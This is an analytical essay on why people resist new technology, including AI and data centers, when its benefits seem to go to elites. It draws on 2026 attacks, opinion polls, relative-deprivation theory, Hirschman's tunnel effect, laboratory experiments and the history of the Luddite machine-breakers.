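# Backlash and violence against new technology when its benefits seem reserved for elites

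## What counts as backlash, and three ways to be left out

Backlash against new technology ranges from petitions, lawsuits and votes to broken machines and, very rarely, attacks on people. It often comes from people who think that a few will get the benefits while everyone else bears the burdens. Two violent examples date from April 2026. On April 6, someone fired 13 bullets into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers" (Angelo, 2026, *A councilmember backed a data center project*). Four days later, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He faces multiple federal charges (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*).

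Attacks like these are a tiny part of a large and mostly peaceful opposition to AI, which has grown as the technology has spread. Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, described a Pew Research poll in which American adults viewed AI very negatively despite using it more than ever. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compiled five surveys of randomly chosen respondents, all of which found more dislike than approval. In Pew's survey, 52 percent felt more concerned than excited and 9 percent felt the reverse, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. The wealth is also easy to see. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, are now mainly AI companies and make up 38 percent of the index, according to an anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks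 from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 specialists. Pension funds and small savers also hold some of those shares, so the figure is a poor measure of who is getting rich, though it helps explain why people ask.

### Elite capture and backlash

The phrase "elite capture" comes from development economics, where the usual worry is that a district's leading families will end up with money meant for its poor. The economists Bardhan and Mookherjee describe it as governments implicitly giving more weight to the welfare of richer and more powerful classes when they make and carry out policy. Suppose an official can build a road worth 100 to one landowner or a well worth 150 to the villagers, and builds the road. The official has, perhaps without realizing it, treated each unit of the landowner's gain as worth at least one and a half units of the villagers'.

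*Understanding Elite Capture*, a short survey from the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics (PIDE), collects two kinds of definitions. Some describe a situation in which elites shape development around their own priorities or take its resources for private gain. Others describe a process in which elites divert resources intended for people at the bottom and write policies that protect their own position. The two kinds require different evidence. Figures on income or ownership can establish that a few people hold most of the gains, but showing how they got them means tracing particular decisions. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes one such decision, in which negotiators weakened the stronger environmental rules proposed by the European Parliament during the last stage of negotiations over European legislation. The study treats this as a sign of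 what concentrated interests can do. That may well be right, though parliaments also make concessions in ordinary bargaining with governments.

Applied to technology, elite capture means that a small, already powerful group takes most of the gains, or that people believe it does. This stretches the original idea somewhat, because the profits of a private invention, unlike aid money, have no intended recipient. An inventor accused of capture can therefore reply that nobody else had a claim to them. That reply is weaker when the technology depends on things that other people made or share, such as artists' work, a town's water or a public power grid.

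Backlash is organized or widespread resistance to a technology, whatever its form. Most of it is lawful. A town of 12,000 near St. Louis voted out all the incumbents on its council after they approved a data center, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*. Gibson and other Indianapolis councilors now face election campaigns over data centers. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) traces these campaigns to an April warning from organizers with the Black Church Coalition. Lawful backlash also includes strikes, copyright suits and campaigns for moratoria.

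Sabotage is deliberate damage to machines, crops, buildings or power lines. In January 2026 an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, claimed responsibility and described the attack as a blow against the fossil fuel industry and AI's data centers, according to *War Against Technology* by the political violence researcher Lubrano (2026). A winter blackout can hurt people the saboteurs never meant to harm, so sabotage is harder to separate from attacks on people in practice than in theory. Shooting into an occupied house is clearly an attack on people, whatever the shooter intended. Gibson told Mirror Indy (2026) that the attack on his house had endangered his child.

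This range does not describe stages that angry people pass through. Lubrano distinguishes ordinary critics of technology, movements that want to dismantle the whole technological system by legal or peaceful means, and anti-technology extremists, who believe that modern technology as a whole must be destroyed and support violence to that end. Some attackers fit none of these groups. Lubrano counts the Altman and Indianapolis cases as violence by individuals without ties to a particular ideology or network.

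### Livelihoods, burdens and access

"Left out" can mean quite different things, and what people ask for depends on which of them has happened.

The most familiar complaint comes from people who lose their livelihood. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines two centuries ago, made it, and so do many writers, illustrators, voice actors and musicians today. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, they say that companies trained AI on their work without consent or compensation and that the resulting AI is already replacing them. They want companies to stop using their work if they refuse, and to pay them if they agree. Since much of the loss is income, money can in principle make up for that part, though it can't restore an illustrator's standing in the trade.

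The city approved rezoning for the data center that Gibson supported in Martindale-Brightwood, an Indianapolis neighborhood. Residents could object to it even if it didn't threaten their jobs. Data centers are large halls of computers, and they use enough electricity that utility costs typically rise, as The Washington Times (2026) noted in its report on the shooting. Gibson said the project would bring about 300 jobs over three years. The neighbors would live beside it for longer than that, and the burden on them would depend on how much power and water it used and whether it later expanded. A one-time payment when it opened would not resolve these ongoing concerns, so people who bear the burdens or risks of a technology while others profit tend to want it stopped or want a say in how it runs.

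Something similar is true of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. If a company builds a system that might kill everyone, its owners collect the profits while everyone shares the danger, and paying the public a dividend would hardly resolve that complaint. Much of the general unease about AI also looks like a demand for control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) put the share at 64 percent, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want development slowed but not stopped.

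People who want a technology and can't get it are in nearly the opposite position. AIDS patients in poor countries who could not afford patented drugs did not object to the drugs. They wanted lower prices or permission to make cheap copies, and halting production would have been the worst outcome for them. Complaints about access to AI are so far mostly predictions. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warned that concentrating AI resources in the global north will open an economic and digital divide with the global south. Another, discussing farm technology in *Expert Assessment*, imagined a future in which private companies have access that the public sector can never match. These worries are informed, but few measurements support them yet. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a research review,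 lists the concentration of gains among a few actors as a recurring finding but notes that few empirical studies deal with concentration of power.

These demands conflict, which makes backlash hard to reduce. Cheaper AI for a clinic that has none probably means another data center near someone's home and more competition for the voice actor. A moratorium on new data centers helps the residents but does little for the actor and delays the clinic's access. A well-meaning company can also address the wrong complaint, for instance by offering a free subscription to an illustrator whose clients have just switched to the same product. Because "sharing" can refer to any of these remedies, the word is less useful than it sounds.

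People also disagree about whether one fear of AI crowds out the others. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that when debate and protest turn to a hypothetical AI escaping human control, they push aside questions about data ownership, resource extraction, centralized power and the division of gains. Poll respondents, at least, seem able to hold several worries at once. In October 2026, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 54 percent a high risk of greater economic inequality and 33 percent a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). These results show that distribution remains a concern, but they don't refute the paper's argument, which is about public discussion rather than private belief.

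### Believing that others gain

All of this assumes that people know who gains, and often they don't. In *Misperceiving Inequality*, Gimpelson and Treisman (2018) used large surveys from many countries to compare what people thought about inequality with the actual figures. People had little idea how unequal their country was, how that was changing or where they themselves stood. Demand for redistribution and reports of conflict between rich and poor correlated strongly with the level of inequality people perceived, but not with the actual level. Causation could run partly the other way, since people who already feel a conflict between rich and poor may see more inequality as a result. Reporting a conflict also doesn't mean taking part in it. Still, the finding is a good reason to treat the actual division of gains and people's beliefs about it as separate causes.

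The October ABC News poll supports this too, with 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of AI increasing inequality. Both groups live in the same economy, so something other than the economic facts must account for much of the 30-point gap. Answers were similar across income groups, although one might have expected people with less money to worry more. And 50 percent called AI good for them personally, while only 42 percent called it good for society. So some people find AI useful but think it is bad for the country, and a better product won't change their minds.

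The grievance can still be real, because people can be badly informed about inequality in general and right about their own electricity bill. The facts about AI are also unsettled. The same expert who pointed to the stock index called the data on productivity and labor inconclusive. Until the data are clearer, people will judge by what they can see, and a share price or a building site is easier to see than a small gain spread over millions of users.

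### Rare violence and famous cases

The evidence is thinnest on violence, mainly because violence is so rare. ABC News reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centers. That is roughly 180 million adults. Even if a hundred of them attacked someone over it, which is far more than anything on record, that would be fewer than one opponent in a million. Almost everyone who attacks a data center's backers presumably dislikes data centers, but knowing that someone dislikes them is almost no help in predicting whether that person will attack. Companies and police forces want to know how likely a person with a grievance is to become violent, but famous cases only show how likely a violent person is to have had a grievance, which is a far higher probability.

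The famous cases are also famous because they turned violent. Histories of technology cover the Luddites but seldom the trades that shrank without a riot. Someone who reads only about the violent episodes will find unequal gains in most of them and may conclude that unequal gains lead to violence. Testing that conclusion would require studying places with the same grievance and no violence just as closely. For data centers, that means nearly every town that has fought one. *Beyond Misuse*, a theoretical article, argues that AI is creating the structural conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence, partly by reordering labor markets. It may be right about the conditions, but they affect everyone in a society, so they can't explain why one person in millions turns to violence.

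Individual attacks also have their own causes. The man accused of the Altman attack has pleaded not guilty, and his attorney says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Before the attack, he allegedly wrote that he expected human extinction, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The best-known attack of the AI era is therefore a doubtful example of anger at an elite keeping the benefits for itself.

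Trends are also hard to detect when attacks are rare. If a country averages two such attacks a year and they happen independently of one another, chance alone will produce four or more in about one year in seven. The effect of a policy that halved the danger, or a speech that doubled it, could go unnoticed for a long time. Copycat attacks make trends even harder to detect, because a bad year may reflect a single widely reported case that set off several others.

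Lubrano (2026) notes in *A Silent Escalation* that no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists and that many are recorded under other labels. Researchers have often classified even Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology, as an environmentalist. Tallies exist for some groups, such as the Vulkangruppe, which has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. Lubrano observes that attacks by left-wing and anarchist groups in Europe, which include many of the anti-technology ones, mostly hit property and seldom cause casualties. Lubrano nevertheless sees a quiet escalation in recent years, which is plausible, but without a consistent count it is hard to separate a rise in attacks from a rise in attention to them. Attacks can also be hard to classify. Two days after the firebomb, two people allegedly shot at Altman's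 house from a car, and it is unclear whether they were targeting him.

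## How unequal gains become a grievance

Most people who get less than others from a new technology never sign a petition against it, and many don't feel wronged. Whether they feel wronged depends on whom they compare themselves with, what they think they deserve and what they expect to happen next. Social scientists call this feeling relative deprivation, the sense of having less than one is entitled to, judged against other people or one's own expectations.

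### Whom people compare themselves with

The term "relative deprivation" comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Airmen complained more about promotion than military policemen did, although the air corps promoted its men much faster. *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, by Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, recounts the sociologist Samuel Stouffer's explanation that airmen compared themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted. Stouffer's team hadn't measured these comparisons but inferred them afterwards to explain the result, and researchers have been tempted to use the concept this way ever since.

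In 1966 the British sociologist W. G. Runciman used the idea of relative deprivation to explain why so many people tolerate so much inequality. According to *Social Comparisons and Social Order* (Rose, 2006), Runciman found that people mostly compared their incomes with those of others in similar situations and had little idea how high incomes went. On his definition, people feel deprived of something when they lack it, know of others who have it, want it and think they could realistically get it. By this logic, an illustrator may feel little resentment about the fortune of an AI company's founder, but a good deal when a colleague who uses the company's product takes over one of the illustrator's old clients.

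Television and the internet may have widened these comparisons since the 1960s, though Rose doubts that watching celebrities makes many people feel deprived. People who know about an injustice also don't always protest. In a British study from the 1980s that Rose co-wrote, many respondents thought the division of rewards was unjust but that nobody could change it. The researchers called this attitude "informed fatalism".

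The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr gave the idea its best-known form in the 1970 book *Why Men Rebel*. Gurr defined relative deprivation as the gap people perceive between the goods and conditions they believe they are entitled to and those they think they can get and keep. The definition doesn't mention actual income. The gap can open when people's prospects get worse, or when their prospects improve more slowly than their sense of what they are owed grows. Gurr thought rebellion also depended on whether people believed political action was justified and useful, how well they had organized, and whether the government could repress their anger or give it another outlet. In *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr (2011) preferred the plainer terms "grievances" and "sense of injustice", and called it a mistake to have suggested that people who react violently to injustice are non-rational.

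Runciman's and Gurr's theories imply different reactions to losing hope. Losing hope should make people resigned if, as Runciman argues, they feel deprived only of what they think they could realistically have. It should make them angrier if, as Gurr argues, what matters is the gap between what they think they deserve and what they think they can get. Later researchers dropped Runciman's feasibility condition and kept two others, wanting something one lacks and feeling that one deserves it (Walker and Smith, *Relative Deprivation*, 2002). That seems right for people who had something and lost it, such as a voice actor who has no prospect of getting the work back but still feels entitled to it.

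### The tunnel effect

Other people's success can also be welcome when it suggests that one's own will follow. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) compares a developing economy to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts to move, a driver stuck in the left lane cheers up, because the jam seems to have cleared and the left lane should move next. If the left lane stays stuck while the right lane keeps moving, the driver begins to suspect foul play, and eventually some drivers in the left lane get angry enough to cross the line illegally.

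The tunnel effect is people's early tolerance of others getting ahead, which they take as a sign that their own prospects will improve. This expectation can outweigh envy for a while. Hirschman, who wrote the main text on the effect, likened the tolerance to a credit that falls due. Waiting is enough to turn the mood, even without a crash or scandal, so rulers may get no warning. For a company introducing a new technology, a calm first few years are therefore weak evidence that people have accepted how the gains are divided.

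Hirschman's evidence for the hopeful phase included a 1961 survey in the favelas, or shantytowns, of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half the respondents said their situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten saw no change. Most still said industrial growth had benefited people like them, and pointed to jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found. The evidence for the angry phase is much weaker. Hirschman mentions Brazil and Mexico as countries where tolerance had run out, but he didn't measure the change, and he left it to historians to check whether the theory fits actual revolutions.

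Rothschild's mathematical appendix shows how the turn can happen. One group's income grows at a steady rate *g* while the other group's stays flat. At time *t*, the satisfaction of the people left behind has changed by

(*b* + *c*e^(−*ht*)) × *gt*

Here *b* is how they feel about the others' income in itself (negative if they envy it), *c* is how strongly they at first expect to share in it, and *h* is how fast that expectation fades. If they feel no envy (*b* = 0), their satisfaction rises until *t* = 1/*h* and then falls back to where it started. If *h* is 0.2 a year, satisfaction peaks after five years. If they feel envy, satisfaction eventually falls below its starting point and keeps falling.

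The same turn can occur when everyone's income rises. Suppose that office workers and the owners of an AI company both start at an income of 100. The owners gain 10 a year and the workers gain 2, but the workers think it would be fair for them to gain half as much as the owners. At first they are confident of reaching that fair income, but they grow less confident each year. Following Gurr, their grievance is the income they think fair minus the income they expect to reach. The income they expect is their current income plus a fraction of its shortfall from the fair income, and that fraction is the chance they give themselves of closing the shortfall.

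| Year | Owners' income | Workers' income | Income workers think fair | Chance they give themselves | Income they expect | Grievance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 104 | 110 | 90% | 109.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 150 | 110 | 125 | 60% | 119 | 6 |
| 10 | 200 | 120 | 150 | 10% | 123 | 27 |

By year ten the workers are 20 percent richer than when they started, but their grievance is 45 times what it was in year two. It grows this much because the widening shortfall and the loss of confidence multiply each other. The wider shortfall would have raised the grievance only to 3 if the workers had kept their 90 percent confidence, and the loss of confidence would have raised it only to 5.4 if the shortfall had stayed at 6. The result also depends heavily on what the workers consider fair. If they thought the owners had earned their entire rise, they would see their own 120 as fair and have no grievance.

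Hirschman expected the tunnel effect to fail, or never to start, where people see a barrier between themselves and those who are getting ahead. If the gains go mainly to one ethnic group, one region or foreigners, everyone else may suspect exploitation from the beginning. People who put others' success down to favoritism rather than luck also have no reason to expect a turn of their own. Hirschman therefore thought that tolerance would decline as a few large firms came to dominate an economy, even if wealth became no more concentrated, because people would blame their exclusion on the system instead of bad luck.

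In a community that believes there is only so much to go around, people sometimes take a neighbor's gain as a warning that someone else will lose, and what looks like envy may be worry. This describes much of the anger about AI better than the traffic jam analogy does. When a studio replaces an illustrator with an image generator, the studio saves the fee that the illustrator loses. Other illustrators have good reason to expect the same, and they may never have gone through a hopeful phase.

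Helping a few people share in the gains won't necessarily reduce the grievance. Smith and Huo (2014), summarizing research for policymakers, wrote that the size of a gap matters less than how people explain it and whether they think anything can be done about it. They warned that policies which move people into more advantaged settings can backfire by leading people to compare themselves with those who are better off, particularly if very few benefit. If a company lays off 1,000 people and retrains 20 of them, the other 980 might start comparing themselves with those 20.

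### Paying to destroy other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) used real money to test how much it matters that an advantage looks undeserved. They brought 116 people, mostly students, to a laboratory at Warwick University in groups of four. Screens separated the players, and all decisions were anonymous. The players first spent ten rounds betting with doblons, an experimental currency worth 0.6 pence each. Two players in each group got 130 doblons a round and the other two got 100. The favored pair then received another 500 doblons each solely because their surnames came early in the alphabet, and everyone in the room knew this. By the end of the betting, the favored players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

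Each player could then "burn" the others' money, paying 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 of a doblon, depending on the session, for each doblon destroyed. Burning earned a player nothing, and there was no later round in which a tough reputation could help, so neither a purely selfish player nor a generous one would have burned anything. Yet 62.5 percent of players did, and the average player lost nearly half of what they had.

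Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 0.25 to nearly stop the burning, but it didn't. The amount burned fell at that price from about 940 doblons per player to about 525, but the share of players who burned something didn't fall reliably. Some players may have misunderstood the rules, so in about half the sessions the experimenters explained aloud that burning couldn't make anyone richer. Among players who had clearly understood, 58 percent still burned after hearing this.

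Richer players lost more. Players who had received no gift targeted others' gift money much more than their betting winnings, burning roughly one extra doblon for each doblon of gift. Players who had received gifts concentrated on winnings instead. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that they expected an attack and were retaliating in advance. One of them, who had also won the most, admitted to having "fried them first". Almost all the rich players had received gifts, which makes it hard to separate resentment of wealth from resentment of unearned wealth. A companion experiment that Zizzo ran at Oxford varied the two separately, and players destroyed more when the advantage had come about unfairly.

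These results are good evidence that ordinary people will pay to take away a gain they consider undeserved, even if they get nothing for it, but poor evidence about how many would commit sabotage. The players broke no law and risked no injury to anyone. Some probably deleted other people's money just because they had been given a grid with no other use. Others may have thought they would lose their own money anyway, so they had little reason not to spend it on revenge. Since sabotage is rare outside the laboratory, the wish to see an undeserved gain disappear must be far more common than the willingness to break the law over it. Evidence about people who took that risk has to come from cases like the Swing riots of the 1830s, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines.

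### Does relative deprivation predict protest?

The theory of relative deprivation is intuitively appealing, but it did poorly when tested against data. Walker and Smith write that by the 1980s critical reviews had pushed it out of favor among researchers on social movements, who turned to the money, members and organization that a movement needs. Many grievances never produce a movement, so grievance alone can't explain why movements form. Gurr largely agreed about organization, accepting that the immediate source of political action is whether and how people organize.

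Smith and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled results from 210 studies, with 186,073 respondents, to find out whether the theory or the measurements had failed. They found that results had often been weak and inconsistent, and that much of this came from how researchers had measured deprivation. Many had asked people whether they saw a gap but not whether it made them angry. Studies that measured anger or resentment found significantly stronger links to people's attitudes and behavior.

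The links were also stronger when researchers matched the kind of deprivation to the kind of response. Runciman had distinguished feeling deprived as an individual from feeling that one's group is deprived. A copywriter who thinks "I should have kept my job" may retrain or fall ill from stress, while one who thinks "they are doing this to copywriters" is more likely to join a protest. This helps explain why a company can settle with individuals one at a time and still face anger from others in the trade.

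The stronger link found with better measures may arise partly because asking people whether they are angry about an injustice to their group overlaps with asking whether they would protest. Saying that one would protest is also very different from protesting. Another meta-analysis, *Cultural values moderate the impact of relative deprivation*, drew on 303 results from 31 countries and found stronger effects in more individualistic nations. Findings from the United States may therefore overstate the effects of relative deprivation elsewhere.

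Walker and Smith describe a study of Black South Africans before and after the end of apartheid, in which ratings of deprivation shifted but attitudes toward white groups hardly did. They also describe research on members of environmental groups suggesting that relative deprivation doesn't explain every kind of protest. For example, in protests over technology, someone who opposes a data center because of its noise, or marches because they fear human extinction, needn't feel poorer than anyone else. *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (van Zomeren et al., 2008) treats injustice as one of three main predictors of joint action, along with identifying with a group and believing that acting together can work.

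Research on civil war also finds that inequality between ethnic or regional groups predicts war better than income inequality among individuals, which has mostly been a poor predictor. This fits Hirschman's argument about divided societies. A plausible reason is that poor people scattered across a country have little in common except their poverty, while a disadvantaged region or ethnic group may already have leaders, meeting places and a shared story about who wronged them. Civil wars are very different from quarrels over technology, so the findings are little help in estimating how likely violence over AI is. But they do suggest that a country's overall inequality matters less than whether the people who lose from AI already belong to the same town, trade or political party.

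### Does automation seem unfair?

Reading about workers who lose their jobs to machines often doesn't make people want the government to step in, as it should if unequal gains were enough to cause resentment. For *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) surveyed a sample of 2,977 Americans that matched the population in age, income, education and other respects. They all read a short news story about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce. Some read that machines would replace the workers, while others were given no reason. Ladreit then asked for their views on retraining, financial help for the unemployed, taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs and immigration.

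On average, learning that machines were the cause did not change people's support for these policies. Ladreit found two likely reasons. Respondents didn't see automation as especially unfair to workers, and those who read about machines were more likely to think the firm was justified. This group also became more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

Ladreit measured how much the cause of a layoff adds to the effect of the layoff itself, and found that machines add little. This doesn't mean people were indifferent, since about three-quarters of those who read about unexplained layoffs already supported retraining and financial help. Foreign competition adds more, perhaps because people feel cheated more easily by a foreign rival than by a machine. In an earlier experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik, which Ladreit summarizes, layoffs due to trade led to strong demand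 for protection, while layoffs due to automation had fairly small effects.

For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. They then told about half of the workers the average risk that people in the same occupation had given in an earlier survey. The higher this average was relative to a worker's own guess, the more income tax and the higher a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) the worker wanted. Among those who learned of a risk at least 50 points above their own guess, the preferred average tax rate rose by 4 percentage points and the preferred basic income more than doubled.

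Workers who got bad news also said they were more likely to join a union, but no more likely to retrain or change occupation. They were less inclined to vote in the next presidential election. These are stated intentions, and the drop in interest in voting may not last. It is still worth watching, because people who expect to lose their jobs and have given up on elections have one less lawful way to object.

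Differences in design explain much of the apparent conflict. Golin and Rauh told people about their own occupation and gave the comparison group no information about risk. Ladreit told people about strangers in a food factory, and the comparison group had just read about mass layoffs. Fairness also matters. In an experiment by Jeffrey, which Golin and Rauh cite, descriptions of automation that stressed fairness raised support for redistribution. Most of these experiments mention only the downsides of automation, as Magistro, Loewen and colleagues note in *Automation and AI Research Project*, so they can't show how people react when they also hear about the benefits.

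An experiment could also miss a backlash altogether if it doesn't ask about restricting the technology itself. Most of the experiments asked about taxes, benefits, trade and immigration, which are remedies for losing a job, but someone angry at a technology may want to restrict it. Ladreit notes that when Wu (2022) gave people a similar story about automation, they became more willing to limit companies' use of new technology, even though their average views on trade and immigration didn't change.

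Ladreit collected data before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, as did Golin and Rauh. Ladreit's story was about factory machines, an old and familiar kind of automation. Neither experiment tested how the public reacts to a technology that seems unfair from the start, which is the complaint of artists who object that companies trained AI on their work without permission. People who excused the food manufacturer might not excuse an AI company.

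### Who people think will gain from AI

More recent survey evidence suggests that people already disagree about who benefits from AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, July 2026) describes a study in which Borwein and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would assist workers or replace them. They grouped respondents statistically by their pattern of answers and found four sets of beliefs.

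The most optimistic people expect AI to help workers do their jobs and to bring everyone cheaper, better products. They are in roughly the position of Hirschman's hopeful driver. The most pessimistic think that companies will use AI to replace workers and save money, and that consumers will suffer as well. If they are right, other people's gains are not a sign that their own will follow. Optimists tend to want government to support education, retraining and help for people changing industries, while those who feel threatened prefer that it delay or stop job losses through regulation or even bans on some systems. Offering retraining is therefore unlikely to calm someone who thinks the next job will disappear too.

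Beliefs about AI followed party lines in both Borwein and colleagues' survey and the October 2026 ABC News poll. Some people may base their view of AI on what happens at work, but others probably take theirs from politicians they already trust. A change in party rhetoric could affect the views of this second group more than a change in their pay.

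## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Thousands of English workers took part in machine-breaking in the early nineteenth century, despite the risk of being hanged or transported to Australia. The Luddites led a wave of attacks in the textile trades from 1811, and farm workers led a larger one, the Swing riots, from 1830. The Swing riots affected so many parishes that economists have been able to estimate how much a labor-saving machine contributed to them.

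### Petitions and lost protections

The stocking frame, a hand-operated knitting machine, had been in use for about two hundred years when the Luddites started smashing it. Knitters earned their living on these frames, and many rented them from hosiers, the merchants who bought their stockings. The knitters objected to how some hosiers ran the trade. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* lists their complaints: low prices for finished work, payment in goods instead of cash, the use of workers who had never served an apprenticeship, and larger frames for making "cut-ups", a cheaper and poorer product.

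Knitters had been taking such complaints to Parliament for decades. In the late 1770s they petitioned for a law to regulate their wages and the use of apprentices. When the bill failed, a crowd sacked the houses of Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against it, and destroyed about 300 frames.

A sixteenth-century statute protected weavers in the woollen trades by barring employers from hiring people who hadn't served an apprenticeship. A Gloucestershire weavers' society with 3,000 members campaigned to extend it to the new loomshops, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. Petitions failed, including one that supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. Soldiers broke up mass meetings of weavers in Manchester and shot two people dead. A two-week strike won a 20 percent raise, but employers cut wages again when trade slowed in late 1810, while food prices were rising sharply.

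This looks like a case of closed channels, where people believe that courts, votes, unions and petitions can no longer help them. The fit is imperfect because the repealed statute covered wool, while the first Luddite attacks came in hosiery, where knitters had failed to win protection. Griffin, following the historian Adrian Randall, also doubts that any of this made the attacks inevitable.

### The Luddite campaign

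The campaign began in February and early March 1811, when knitters at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, broke into workshops and removed the jack-wires, without which a frame couldn't knit. They left the wires in local churches and offered to return them if the hosiers met their terms, but the hosiers did not. On March 11 a large crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham's market place to complain. Magistrates dispersed them, and that night some of the knitters went to Arnold and destroyed about 60 frames. After two more weeks of attacks, a public meeting condemned the violence but agreed to restore the old piece rates, and the district was mostly quiet until the autumn.

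Then trade got worse, and hosiers made more use of wide frames, which let them replace men with lower-paid women. On November 10 a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker was killed, but the others got in and broke every wide frame, leaving the standard ones alone. By the end of the month the attacks had spread to Derbyshire and Leicestershire. The attackers now also broke some standard frames, if the owners paid reduced wages or employed women to work them. So these men were partly defending a male trade against cheaper female workers, who also had a claim to a living.

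The attackers called their leader General Ludd, after a Ned Lud who had reportedly broken frames in Leicester in 1779. No such general existed, but the name let scattered groups sign their threatening letters as if they belonged to one army.

Parliament responded with the Frame-Breaking Act of March 1812, which raised the maximum penalty for breaking a frame from fourteen years' transportation to death. Supporters argued that the authorities had tried everything else. Opponents, including the poet Lord Byron in his first speech in the House of Lords, disputed this. Judges seem never to have sentenced anyone to death under the act, since older laws already allowed them to hang rioters. Parliament replaced the death penalty with transportation for life less than two years later, then restored the death penalty in 1817.

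By the time the act passed, the center of the trouble had moved north. In the West Riding of Yorkshire the attackers were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. They attacked shearing frames, which did the same job by machine, starting near Huddersfield in February 1812. Within about two weeks of the first attacks in and around Leeds, most frames there outside the largest mills had been broken or had been dismantled by their frightened owners. The croppers then turned to the large mills. About 300 of them wrecked one at Horbury on April 9. Three days later soldiers and the owner, William Cartwright, beat back an assault on the mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died.

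After Rawfolds, some of the croppers decided to kill mill owners. Cartwright survived an attempt on his life, but four men ambushed and fatally shot another owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from Huddersfield market. One of the four informed on the other three, who were hanged at York. Elsewhere in the north, the movement became harder to tell apart from other unrest. Lancashire crowds broke power looms, but they also rioted over food prices and raided houses for weapons. Griffin notes that there was relatively little machine-breaking in Lancashire.

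The government eventually sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies. Organized machine-breaking in the textile trades of Yorkshire and Lancashire ended because the repression was harsh and because breaking a few frames did little harm to a fully mechanized factory system.

### Bargaining by riot

"Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology, and historians once thought of the real Luddites in much the same way. A 1950 book still dismissed their uprising as "pointless, frenzied". Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that much of the wrecking was "collective bargaining by riot", a way to put pressure on an employer when ordinary strikes were hard to organize, and had nothing to do with disliking machines.

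Hobsbawm explains frame-breaking partly by where knitters worked. They were spread over dozens of villages, had no strike fund and couldn't easily stop a hungry neighbor from taking their work. Breaking a frame stopped production even if someone else was willing to work it. It also hurt the hosier, who usually owned the frame. The town clerk of Nottingham wrote in an 1814 letter that knitters who owned their frames could hurt a firm by refusing to work for it, but that most firms rented frames out and so controlled their workers. He thought breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective method against those firms.

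If Hobsbawm is right, workers should have attacked whatever hurt the employer, new or old, and stopped when they got their terms. They often did. Weavers in the west of England destroyed wool, cloth and looms in 1726 and 1727 and won something like a collective contract. Northumberland miners burned pit machinery in the 1740s and won a large raise, although their jobs depended on that machinery. In Nottinghamshire the attacks died down when piece rates rose and returned when the hosiers' practices got worse. Hobsbawm had a stake in the argument, since he was writing against historians who thought early workers had lashed out blindly, but the Midlands evidence supports him well.

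Hobsbawm's account of machine-breaking as bargaining over pay fits Yorkshire less well. The shearing frame made the croppers' skill unnecessary, so no piece rate would have settled the dispute, and they wanted the frames gone. Hobsbawm accepts that some workers did oppose the machines themselves, but replies that even then they were selective. In Lancashire around 1780, rioters spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and smashed the larger ones that only a factory could use. Machines were also only one of several threats to the living of the silk weavers of Spitalfields in London, who rioted over labor-saving looms in 1675, printed cotton in 1719, immigrants who worked for less in 1736 and wage cuts in the 1760s.

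The croppers were trying to stop a machine, while the Midlands knitters were mostly trying to win better terms. Neither group rejected machinery as such. An employer can settle much more easily with people who want better terms than with people whose trade the machine abolishes.

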